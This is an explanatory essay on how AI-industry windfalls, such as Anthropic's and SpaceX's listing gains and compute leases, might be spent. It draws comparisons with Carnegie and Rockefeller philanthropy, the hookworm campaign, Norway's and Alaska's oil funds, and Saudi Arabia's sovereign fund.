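# How AI Windfalls Are Spent: Safety, Public Goods and Prestige Projects

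## What an AI windfall is and who controls it

A windfall is a gain far larger than the return that would have persuaded people to invest. In artificial intelligence (AI), windfalls have gone mostly to a handful of companies, their founders, staff and investors, and the firms that supply their chips and data centres. The recipients can spend the money on making AI systems safer, on goods that everyone can use, or on projects that mainly bring them prestige, or they can reinvest it in the AI business.

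The definition is open to dispute because part of any large gain is compensation for risk. An investor who backs ten young companies and expects nine to fail needs the survivor to return about ten times the stake to break even, so a tenfold return on that company is not a windfall. Published figures give the whole gain, so they set only an upper limit on the windfall.

Compute is the computing power that companies and researchers use to train, study and run AI systems. They measure it in operations (single calculations by a chip), chip-hours or money. For example, in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to lease about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot. SpaceX is Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and it had bought his AI company xAI earlier that year. The price is $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing prospectus.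 That works out at roughly 237 million chip-hours a month at a little over $5 each, including the storage and networking around the chips.

Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, rather than to make them more capable. A public good is something that many people can use at once and from which it is hard to exclude anyone, such as published research or the control of an infectious disease. Safety research becomes a public good only when it is published, so a company that pays for research on a safety technique but keeps the technique to itself has not produced one.

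A prestige project is spending that mainly brings status or visible achievement to the person who decides on it, and that continues even where the stated benefit could be had for less money. It can also produce a public good, because "prestige" describes what the decider gains and "public good" describes who can use the result. The United States sent astronauts to the Moon largely to outdo the Soviet Union, yet scientists in many countries have studied the rocks they brought back. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for libraries that whole towns could use, and many of them carry his name.

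### Profit, share value and control of compute

Operating profit is the revenue left after the costs of running the business. A company can spend it immediately, without selling anything, but AI developers have had little of it so far. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026.

At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion when it listed on 19 November 2026, or about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times that one quarterly profit. A share price reflects all the profits that buyers expect in later years, so it can rise long before the company earns them. This is why most of the present windfall is share value. SpaceX, which investors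 valued at $1.77 trillion when it listed in June, is another example, though its price also reflects its rocket and satellite internet businesses.

Share value is also the least settled of the three forms. In early October, investors discussed a value of about $2 trillion for Anthropic. By the end of the month, some had lowered that to about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The first trade, at $111.50, brought the value back to around $2 trillion, adding about half a trillion dollars to private and corporate wealth overnight, which could be lost just as quickly.

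Someone has to turn this wealth into cash before it can be spent. The company can raise cash by issuing new shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about 956 million of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering were new, and that the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion. Founders, employees and early investors can also sell shares they already hold, and the company has no say over the money they receive. Most of Anthropic's existing holders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and the co-founders and larger holders must wait up to 365, though exceptions allow about 3.6 billion shares to be sold earlier. Individual stakes can be large. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees held stakes worth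 more than $100 million each after the company listed.

Control of compute means the power to decide what runs on the chips, even if someone else owns them. Anthropic leases chips from SpaceX and chooses how many of the chip-hours go to customers, to training new models or to safety research. SpaceX keeps some control too, because after the first three months either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. SpaceX tells investors that the arrangement permits "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives".

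When a company gives a safety team an hour of compute it has already paid for, the cost is what a customer would have paid for that hour. This cost was high for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Customers wanted more than the company could serve, and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

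### Profits and losses in the listing documents

A company that offers shares to the US public normally has to file a prospectus with independently audited annual accounts, but the quarterly figures in it are usually unaudited. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), is dated 26 October, and an amendment of 2 November added third-quarter figures. The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and, for the third quarter, The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

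| Anthropic, $ billion | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | −0.55 | −1.53 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 | −8.31 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | −41.97 |
| January–June 2026 | 16.29 | −0.69 | −80.75 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | −23.29 |

The last two columns diverge because Anthropic raised part of its capital by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares gain value, the notes do too, and under accounting rules the company must record the increase as a loss, although it pays out no cash. This and similar items made up $72.4 billion of the net loss for the first half of 2026. For 2025 the charge was roughly $34 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The noteholders gain what the company records as a loss, so most of Anthropic's net loss reflects a windfall to its investors.

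Anthropic's cash position supports this reading, since the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that readers should treat the notes as if they were already shares and regard the business as profitable. The operating result is a better guide than the net result, but it only partly supports the view that the business is profitable. The operating loss shrank from 176% of revenue in 2025 to about 4% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third.

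Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blamed its latest loss mainly on expensive short-term compute, but also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, an operating loss of $2.6 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported from the prospectus that its Starlink satellite-internet business earned $1.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the space and AI divisions both lost money. After the listing, SpaceX made a net profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter, and Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays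 off* puts AI revenue at $7.56 billion, almost ten times that of a year earlier. Much of that revenue came from renting out computing capacity, which had become SpaceX's main source of growth and was the largest cost for Anthropic, one of the tenants.

The evidence on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is weaker. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 spent for each dollar earned. It puts the net loss at $60.4 billion and attributes the gap between operating and net loss to the same kind of revaluation as at Anthropic. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's compute and owns part of the company. These figures don't show OpenAI's cash burn, the net cash it uses up. For example, pay in shares adds to an operating loss without using cash, while buying equipment uses cash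 before its full cost is counted in the profit figures.

### The first claim on revenue

AI companies pay for compute before they give any money away. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, well over half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. This spending came to $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and fell to about 55 cents in the first half of 2026. If the ratio kept falling, a growing surplus would be free for other uses.

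However, Anthropic has already promised much of its future revenue to suppliers. Its contracts to buy or lease things, mostly computing capacity, added up to roughly $895.4 billion on 30 September 2026. About $447.5 billion of that is due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion within twelve months. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, so unless revenue grows, the commitments due in those twelve months would exceed it. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, found that most of the cloud deals are noncancelable and that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the money "regardless of actual usage".

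Anthropic's largest compute commitments are to Broadcom (about $161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). Some suppliers are also investors. Google and Amazon each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, AMD, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC together bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. These firms gain both when Anthropic buys compute and when its shares rise.

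SpaceX spends even more relative to its revenue. Its capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres, was $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and AI accounted for $16.4 billion of it, according to Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. The total exceeded the company's revenue of $14.58 billion, but SpaceX could still report a profit because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used. In the first quarter, the company had spent $10.1 billion, including $7.72 billion on AI, as Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* shows. Reports differ on future spending. Sriram reports that SpaceX expects to stay near the third-quarter level, whereas Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* reports that its finance chief expects $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter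 alone.

Established technology companies have also sought cash from investors. In October 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, was seeking up to $95 billion in its largest-ever sale of shares. Because companies spend so heavily, large revenue alone is a poor guide to how much a company is free to give. Not all of that spending is lost to safety or the public, since safety researchers also need chips and a company must serve its customers to have any revenue.

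### Who decides, and who can change the decision

Company boards, founders and the foundations they set up, and states decide how AI windfalls are spent. The legal form in which they hold the money determines how easily they can redirect it.

A company's board decides how to use its profit, the cash it raises by selling new shares, and its compute. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This legal form doesn't require the company to set aside a fixed share of profit for that purpose. Directors can move money between safety, products and donations without changing the charter. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the public purpose with shareholders' interests.

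Who chooses the directors therefore matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. From the filing, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under the terms of SpaceX's listing, Musk held about 82.4% of the votes, enough to elect and remove directors on his own.

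Founders and employees have the most freedom over shares they own themselves. They can pledge to give them away and later withdraw the pledge. Anthropic's co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth, and how far that binds them depends on what they sign.

A gift to a private foundation is much harder to undo. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company, and the donor cannot take that money back for private use. The foundation's board can still move it from one charitable purpose to another within the charter, and donors often sit on that board. US law requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year or pay a tax on the shortfall, but the board chooses the causes. A foundation with $10 billion invested therefore has to distribute about $500 million a year to avoid the tax, and reasonable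 administrative costs of its charitable work count towards that total. Nonprofits can also control companies. For example, the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and its wealth is mainly its stake in the company.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The charity legally controls the money and can refuse a recommendation, but it usually agrees, so in practice the donor can change the cause at any time. Federal law doesn't require an individual account to pay out anything each year, so money can stay there for years.

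Some donors prefer a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form that can make grants, invest for profit or pay individuals directly. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose one in 2015 for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Anthropic plans a company-owned LLC for 5% of its shares but had not yet explained how the fund would be governed when it announced it in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*. No payout rule applies to an LLC, and its owner can change how the money is used unless the founding agreement or another contract prevents it. If the owner is a company, its board normally holds that power.

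States obtain part of a windfall through taxes or by owning shares, and a legislature can redirect the revenue in any budget. Redirecting the money is slower when it is held in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns. The fund's managers choose the investments, while a law or a constitution limits what the government may withdraw. A parliament can usually amend an ordinary law by simple majority, but changing a constitutional limit requires a more difficult procedure, in some places a popular vote.

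## Industrial fortunes: Carnegie and Rockefeller

Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller built two of the largest American fortunes of the late nineteenth century, Carnegie in steel and Rockefeller in oil refining. The modern philanthropic foundation began with men like them, who set up permanent organisations to address the root causes of social problems, according to an Associated Press article on KSL. Their gifts are more than a century old, so researchers have had time to check what some of the gifts achieved.

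### The size of the fortunes and the main gifts

In 1901 Carnegie sold his steel company to a group led by the banker J. P. Morgan for $480 million. His own share was about $226 million, roughly 1% of what the US economy produced that year. Rockefeller's fortune peaked in 1913 at about $900 million, about 2.3% of annual output and more than the roughly $715 million the federal government spent that year. The US economy now produces more than $30 trillion a year, and 2.3% of that would be about $700 billion.

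At least part of Rockefeller's wealth was a windfall, because a monopoly earns more than it needs to attract investors. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of his company, Standard Oil, as an illegal monopoly. Investors then bid up the shares of the successor companies, which made Rockefeller richer.

The main gifts, in dollars of the time, were:

| Donor | Recipient or purpose | Approximate amount |
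|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | Carnegie Corporation of New York, a general-purpose foundation | $125 million |
| Carnegie | About 2,500 public library buildings, most of them in the US | $56 million |
| Carnegie | Carnegie Institution of Washington, for scientific research | $22 million |
| Carnegie | Scottish universities | $10 million |
| Carnegie | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $10 million |
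| Carnegie | Peace Palace in The Hague, which houses an international court | $1.5 million |
| Rockefeller | Rockefeller Foundation, mainly for public health and medicine | $183 million |
| Rockefeller | General Education Board, for schools, universities and medical schools | $129 million |
| Rockefeller | Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research | $60 million |
| Rockefeller | University of Chicago | $35 million |
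| Rockefeller | Hookworm campaign in the American South | $1 million |

Carnegie gave away about $350 million, or around nine-tenths of his fortune. Rockefeller gave away about $540 million and passed nearly as much to his son. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Some of Carnegie's spending was openly for display. In Wyoming, he paid to excavate a dinosaur that scientists named *Diplodocus carnegii*, and he sent plaster casts of its skeleton to museums in London, Berlin, Paris and other capitals. Rockefeller put his name on his foundation and his medical institute, but not on the University of Chicago.

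### "The Gospel of Wealth"

Carnegie set out his reasons in an 1889 essay, first published as "Wealth" and soon known as "The Gospel of Wealth". He assumed that industrial competition would concentrate money in few hands, and thought society gained from this overall. He asked what the rich should do with the money left after providing modestly for their families.

Carnegie saw three ways to dispose of a fortune. A rich man could leave it to his children, but Carnegie thought large inheritances usually harmed the heirs. He could leave it to the public in his will, but heirs and courts often frustrated such plans, and Carnegie saw little merit in giving away money only when one could no longer keep it. He therefore favoured heavy taxes on large estates. The third option, which he recommended, was for the owner to spend the surplus on public purposes during his lifetime, using the skill that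 had made him rich. The Giving Pledge of 2010, in which billionaires promise to give away at least half of their wealth, is less strict, since signatories may leave the giving to their wills.

Carnegie also considered paying workers more in the first place. He rejected the idea because he thought they would spend small sums on everyday wants, whereas one large sum could pay for an institution of lasting value. He described the rich man as a trustee who would do better for the poor than they could do for themselves.

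The theologian William Jewett Tucker objected in 1891 that Carnegie was treating charity as a substitute for justice. Carnegie's essay discussed how the rich should return their surplus, but not whether they should have received so much of it. A dispute at Carnegie's steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, strengthened the objection the following year. The company cut wages and locked out the union, at least ten people died in a battle between workers and hired guards, and the union was broken. The workers had no say in whether the money went to wages or libraries, and many worked twelve-hour days that left them little time to read.

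Voters had more say than workers did. Carnegie paid only for the library building. The town had to provide the site and promise to spend a tenth of the grant each year on running the library, so a grant of $10,000 committed taxpayers to $1,000 a year. More than 200 American communities turned an offer down or let it lapse. In Wheeling, West Virginia, unions that remembered Homestead helped defeat the library in a public vote. However, a town could only accept or refuse a library, and could not ask Carnegie for a hospital instead.

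### The hookworm campaign

Hookworms are parasites that usually enter the body through the skin of the feet and feed on blood in the intestine. They cause anaemia and malnutrition and slow children's development. In 1902 the federal zoologist Charles Stiles drew national attention to the worm as a cause of poverty in the South. In 1909 Rockefeller gave $1 million to set up the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission. A notice from the time, headed *Second International Conference on Leprosy*, lists the commission's twelve members, all of whom Rockefeller selected. They included Stiles, several university leaders, Rockefeller's son, his lawyer for charitable matters and one of his business managers.

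The commission worked through the health authorities of eleven southern states. M. H. Boerner, the physician in charge in Texas, described three tasks in *War on the Hookworm* (1912): finding out where the infection was and how bad, getting the sick treated, and stopping people from polluting the soil with human waste. Temporary public clinics provided treatment, and staff taught families to build and use proper outdoor toilets. Field workers first looked for visible signs of the disease, but this proved unreliable. From 1911 they examined samples from schoolchildren under the microscope and found that about 40% of rural children had hookworm.

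The commission also wanted the southern states to create public health agencies with full-time officers and continuing powers of surveillance and regulation, so its bylaws made the states its units of work. No southern state had such an agency before 1909, according to Elman, Feltey and colleagues (2024) in *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South*. When the commission closed abruptly in December 1914, it left new agencies in all eleven states.

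This history partly supports Carnegie's view that a donor can supply what a government will not. The Arkansas legislature called for a board of health in 1880 without funding it, and refused the money again in 1911. But southern states had taken the vote from most Black citizens, so a legislature's refusal did not show what the whole population wanted. Black physicians and community groups had been organising health services since the 1890s, and they asked for clean water, better housing and a fair share of public health spending. Elman and colleagues show that the commission treated Black patients but did not openly challenge segregation, and that it provided its services through short-term clinics.

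The word "eradication" in the commission's name is also an overstatement. The campaign met strong resistance and never reached every county. Hookworm persisted in places for a century, and a 2017 study in rural Alabama found it in 19 of 55 stool samples, according to *Parasitic Infection Surveillance in Mississippi Delta Children*.

### Did the campaign raise schooling and income?

The economist Hoyt Bleakley tried to measure the wider effects. Bleakley (2007), in *Disease and Development*, used the fact that the campaign arrived suddenly in places with very different infection rates. If hookworm had been holding children back, places with more of it should have gained more once treatment began. This method is called difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group of places with the change in another. In simplified form, the equation is:

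outcome = β × (H × E) + place effects + year effects + other factors

Here H is the share of people infected before the campaign and E is exposure to the campaign. The place effects control for lasting differences between areas, and the year effects for changes that affected all areas alike. The coefficient β then measures how much more an outcome improved where infection had been higher.

Bleakley compared schooling across groups of counties in the eleven states, using censuses from before and after the campaign. Up to 1910, the share of children in school was about 1 percentage point lower in areas where the infection rate was 10 percentage points higher. By 1920 this gap had almost disappeared. Adults, who had far less hookworm, showed no clear gains over the same decade, as one would expect if hookworm had caused the gap.

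To study income, Bleakley grouped people by state and year of birth, so those who later moved away still counted toward their birth state. E was now the number of childhood years a person spent under the campaign. It was 0 for anyone born in 1891 or earlier, who had turned 19 by 1910. It then rose by one with each birth year until it reached 19 for those born in 1910 or later. He used typical pay in a person's occupation for the longer comparisons because the census did not record earnings until 1940.

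Bleakley's estimates imply that infection made a child about 20 percentage points less likely to be enrolled in school, and that infection throughout childhood lowered adult wages by about 43%. With 40% of children infected, removing the disease would have raised average adult income by about 17%. Those would be very large returns on a gift of $1 million, though the states and counties also paid some of the cost.

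Roodman (2018), in *Comment*, rebuilt the study from the original printed reports and from census files about 100 times larger than Bleakley's. Roodman was an adviser to GiveWell, which recommends charities. In 2017 it recommended four that treat children for worms, and GiveWell (2017) had counted Bleakley's result as supporting evidence for them.

Roodman agreed that areas with more hookworm caught up, but objected that they had begun to do so decades before the campaign. Hookworm thrived in the warm, sandy soil of the coastal plain, where farming, slavery and schooling had also differed from those in the hills, and those differences could have faded for other reasons. He therefore tested whether these areas caught up faster once the campaign arrived.

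In the larger data set, it did not. If schooling had improved at a steady pace from 1900 to 1920, chance alone would have produced a change of pace at least as large as the observed one 43% to 94% of the time, depending on the measure of schooling and the controls. Occupational income did not rise noticeably faster among people born between 1891 and 1910 than among those born earlier. Bleakley had reported in a footnote that the income effect lost statistical significance when he allowed for more flexible long-term trends.

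FORRT's replication atlas entry *Disease and Development* records Roodman's work as a failed replication, but he reproduced most of Bleakley's tables and graphs in recognisable form and disputed mainly what they prove. He could not trace the remaining differences because Bleakley's original data and code are lost. He chose most of his tests after seeing the data.

These tests could miss a weak or gradual effect. The campaign reached counties in different years and missed some entirely, which would make a sudden change between people born a year or two apart harder to detect. That explanation is less convincing for schooling, because the whole campaign fell between the censuses of 1910 and 1920. The tests can also detect real effects. Roodman's *Comment* on Bleakley's malaria study applied the same methods to malaria eradication and found unusual income gains in formerly malarial areas of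 Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, and perhaps in the United States.

In *Unhooking the Past*, a separate study of longevity, Noghanibehambari and Fletcher linked the death records of men who died between 1975 and 2005 to the counties where they grew up. Men born after the campaign began lived about 1.3 months longer if their county's treatment rate was one standard deviation higher. The gain was about 1.7 times as large for nonwhite men as for white men. The study found no clear gain for people who were already children when the campaign started, although Bleakley's theory predicts that they benefited too. Its evidence on schooling and income is only suggestive.

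The campaign therefore probably improved health somewhat and helped to build state agencies, but the large gains in schooling and income remain unproven.

### Congress and the Walsh Commission

In 1910 Rockefeller's advisers asked Congress for a federal charter for a much larger foundation with very broad purposes. The government was then suing Standard Oil, and President Taft and his attorney general opposed the bill. Critics feared that a permanent fund of that size, run by trustees Rockefeller chose, could influence public life without answering to anyone. Former president Theodore Roosevelt argued that no amount of charity could make up for misconduct in acquiring such a fortune.

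Rockefeller's advisers offered to cap the fund at $100 million and to let a group of senior officials and university presidents veto new trustees. The House passed a revised bill in 1913 but the Senate did not, so Rockefeller turned to New York State, which granted a charter that year without those limits. Opponents in Congress therefore ended up with less public control over the foundation than the advisers had offered.

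In April 1914, Colorado militia and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, and about twenty people died, including eleven children. The Rockefellers controlled the largest mining company involved. Some months later, the Rockefeller Foundation hired Mackenzie King, a future Canadian prime minister, to study industrial relations. John D. Rockefeller Jr. was president of the foundation and a director of the mining company.

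Frank Walsh chaired the US Commission on Industrial Relations, which Congress had created to investigate labour unrest. At its hearings in 1915 he questioned both Rockefellers, and Carnegie also testified. Walsh argued that the Rockefellers could use a charity to shape public opinion on a dispute in which they had a financial interest. He also argued that the money came from underpaid workers, who had no say in how the foundation spent it. Walsh and the commission's labour members supported its final report, which recommended federal charters for large foundations, a limit on their funds, inspection of their finances and public reports.

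Congress adopted none of this at the time. The main change came from the foundation itself, which concentrated on medicine and public health and later paid outside institutions to do social research. Congress did not introduce the payout rule, or limits on dealings between foundations and their donors, until 1969.

### Results and reputations

The achievements are easiest to establish where a gift produced something specific that others could use. Rockefeller Foundation scientists developed a yellow fever vaccine in the 1930s that doctors still use, and researchers at the Rockefeller Institute showed in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. Other scientists might have made both advances later, but there is little doubt about who made them or that people everywhere could benefit. The effects of the peace gifts are the hardest to establish. The Carnegie Endowment opened four years before the First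 World War, and nobody can say whether it prevented any conflict.

The effect on the donors' reputations is harder to measure, because regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s. Public health and publicity were also hard to separate in the hookworm campaign. Elman and colleagues note that hookworm killed fewer people than several other diseases in the South, but that fighting such a notorious worm could quickly win the philanthropists sympathetic national attention. They also note that better toilets would reduce deadlier diseases, so the choice made medical sense too.

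If the campaign was meant to make Rockefeller popular, it had limited success at first. The Senate let his charter fail while the campaign was under way. A Texas medical journal printed a satire, *The Hookworm, the Antidote to Effort; the Germ of Dolce Far Niente* (1911), in which he had come to rob the South of its "hallowed hookworm". After Ludlow the family hired the publicist Ivy Lee, so any later improvement in its standing could have come from his work as well as from the gifts.

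Carnegie's libraries are a better test of whether prestige was the main purpose. In 1916 the economist Alvin Johnson reported to the Carnegie Corporation that many towns were not supporting their libraries properly, and he recommended spending on trained librarians instead of new buildings. The corporation stopped offering new grants for buildings the next year, although they were the most visible part of Carnegie's giving.

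## Oil revenues in Norway, Alaska and Saudi Arabia

Carnegie and Rockefeller owned their fortunes and could use them as they chose. Oil windfalls go mostly to governments, which own the oil in the ground or tax it heavily, so their use is a political decision. Norway saves most of the money in a fund, Alaska pays part of it to residents in cash, and Saudi Arabia has spent heavily on new cities and now on AI data centres.

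### Norway's fund and its spending rule

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. The state also owns part of many oil and gas fields and about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. All its net revenue from these sources goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which received its first deposit in 1996. The fund invests only abroad, because spending so much money at home would push up wages and prices and make Norway's other exports less competitive.

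Every year, parliament withdraws money from the fund to cover the part of the budget that other revenue doesn't pay for. Oil adds to the fund only if petroleum revenue exceeds this withdrawal. In 2025 the surplus was more than 300 billion kroner, but investment returns were about 2,400 billion, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*. The fund therefore now grows mainly from its investments, and a fall in share prices can reduce its value more than a fall in the oil price.

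In 2001 Norway's parliament agreed that withdrawals from the country's oil fund should, over time, match the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation). If the forecast is right, the government can spend this amount every year without reducing the fund's purchasing power. The forecast was 4% in 2001 and has been 3% since the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

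The fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026). That is more than $2 trillion, or about 4 million kroner for each person in Norway. It had grown by 1,416 billion from about 21,267 billion at the start of the year. The rule limits withdrawals to 3% of that opening value, or 638 billion. The Norwegian government planned to withdraw 579 billion, according to *The Revised National Budget* (2026). The table compares that plan with the 3% limit at different fund values.

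| Fund value, billion kroner | 3% of the fund | Planned withdrawal of 579 billion as a share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 21,267 (start of 2026) | 638 | 2.7% |
| 22,683 (end of June 2026) | 680 | 2.6% |
| 15,950 (opening value after a 25% fall) | 479 | 3.6% |

In the last case, the government would have to cut its withdrawal by 100 billion kroner to return to 3%. The rule lets it make the cut gradually and spend more during a recession. A larger loss would be harder to absorb. In *Press conference 12 August* (2026), Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, announced a public discussion and answered yes to the question of whether the fund could "evaporate".

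The rule also permits much more spending when markets rise. The fund's value rose from about 400% of mainland GDP (the output of the economy without oil and shipping) in 2023 to about 490% in 2024, according to the IMF (2025). Three per cent of that increase is 2.7% of mainland GDP, which the government could spend without changing taxes or the rule. In a related study, the IMF (2025) found that the framework had served Norway well, but that spending was growing and tended to rise in good times, when the economy least needs it. It concluded that changing the 3% figure would solve only part of the problem.

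The spending rule is a political guideline, and a majority in parliament can depart from it at any time. Its success probably owes a good deal to institutions that Norway already had when the large Ekofisk oil field was found in 1969. The country had had a constitution since 1814, governments that answered to parliament since 1884, votes for women since 1913 and a professional civil service. Laws passed early in the twentieth century also required private companies to get a licence to build hydropower plants and, in many cases, to hand the plants over to the state after a fixed period. Norwegians were therefore used to treating a natural resource as public property before they had any oil.

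These institutions did not automatically lead to saving. Norway spent much of its early oil revenue, created its oil fund only in 1990, and deposited nothing in it for six years because the budget had no surplus. Britain also had long-established democratic institutions and found oil in the North Sea, but it never set up a national oil fund.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's legislators quickly spent nearly $900 million of early oil revenue, and in 1976 voters responded by writing the Alaska Permanent Fund into the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties must go into the fund's principal. Legislators can spend the fund's investment earnings but not the principal.

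Since 1982, the state has used some of these earnings to pay an annual dividend to almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for at least a year, including children. The formula in state law divides about a tenth of the fund's total net income over five years equally among the recipients. The payment ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015. The formula is still in the law, but since 2016 legislators have chosen the amount themselves, according to the Juneau Empire.

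A common objection to such payments is that people will stop working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested this for Alaska. Nearly everyone in the state receives the dividend, so they could not compare recipients with non-recipients. Instead, they compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that resembled it in employment, age, education and industry before the dividend began. For employment, the average combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If the dividend discouraged work, employment in Alaska should have fallen below that of synthetic Alaska after 1982.

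Alaska's oil dividend did not reduce employment. From 1982 to 2014, the share of people in work averaged 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in a comparison group built from other states. Jones and Marinescu repeated the calculation 1,836 times for other states and starting years, and 94% of these placebo tests produced a larger difference. The share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, from about 10% of the adult population, and only 2% of the placebo tests produced a change that large. The increase was greatest among married women. Some may have moved from full-time to part-time work and others may have taken a job for the first time, but the data don't show how many did each.

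The finding that Alaska's dividend had no effect on employment is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. Jones and Marinescu calculated from earlier research that the extra income alone should lower employment by 1.7 points and that spending it in the local economy should raise employment by 1.0 points. The expected net fall of 0.7 points is well inside the interval, so the study makes a large fall in employment unlikely but cannot exclude a small one. The average family received about $3,900 a year, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a dividend large enough to live on.

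Paying for the dividend has been the greater difficulty. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so it had few other sources of revenue when oil prices fell after 2014. The governor vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, and the state supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the dividend like any other spending. In 2018 legislators began using the fund's earnings for public services as well as dividends.

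Alaska law now limits annual withdrawals from the fund's earnings to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, this draw supplies more than 66% of the state's general fund revenue, while the Juneau Empire puts the figure at 50% to 60% in an ordinary year. The limit is well above Norway's 3%, and Alaska's fund keeps its value only if it earns at least 5% after inflation or receives enough new money to make up the difference.

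Alaska's dividend and public services now come out of the same draw from the state's oil fund. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024) reported that budget negotiators had settled on a dividend of roughly $1,360, or 25% of the draw. Paying out the entire draw would have given each recipient about $5,400 and left nothing from the fund for schools or health care. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, and Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers widely considered the old formula unaffordable. Even so, only the state's education and health departments cost more than the dividend that year.

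For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed paying the full formula dividend of about $3,650. This would have created a $1.5 billion deficit and used more than half of the state's budget reserve, according to the Juneau Independent. News From The States (2026) reported that the Republican minority in the House wanted to put money towards the formula dividend, while the majority coalition favoured state services. The House approved $1,500 and the Senate $1,000. The final payment was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief that higher oil prices made possible.

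Cutting Alaska's dividend works like a tax of the same amount on every resident. A $1,000 cut takes $4,000 from a family of four, whether it is rich or poor. Because the dividend is paid in cash, residents have a strong reason to defend it, and since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Schools and clinics bring less visible benefits to each voter, so they are at a disadvantage in the annual budget negotiations.

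### Saudi Arabia: from The Line to HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), has about $1 trillion in assets. Its chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler. PIF invests mostly at home, to make the economy less dependent on oil. No elected parliament sets its annual spending or can stop a project.

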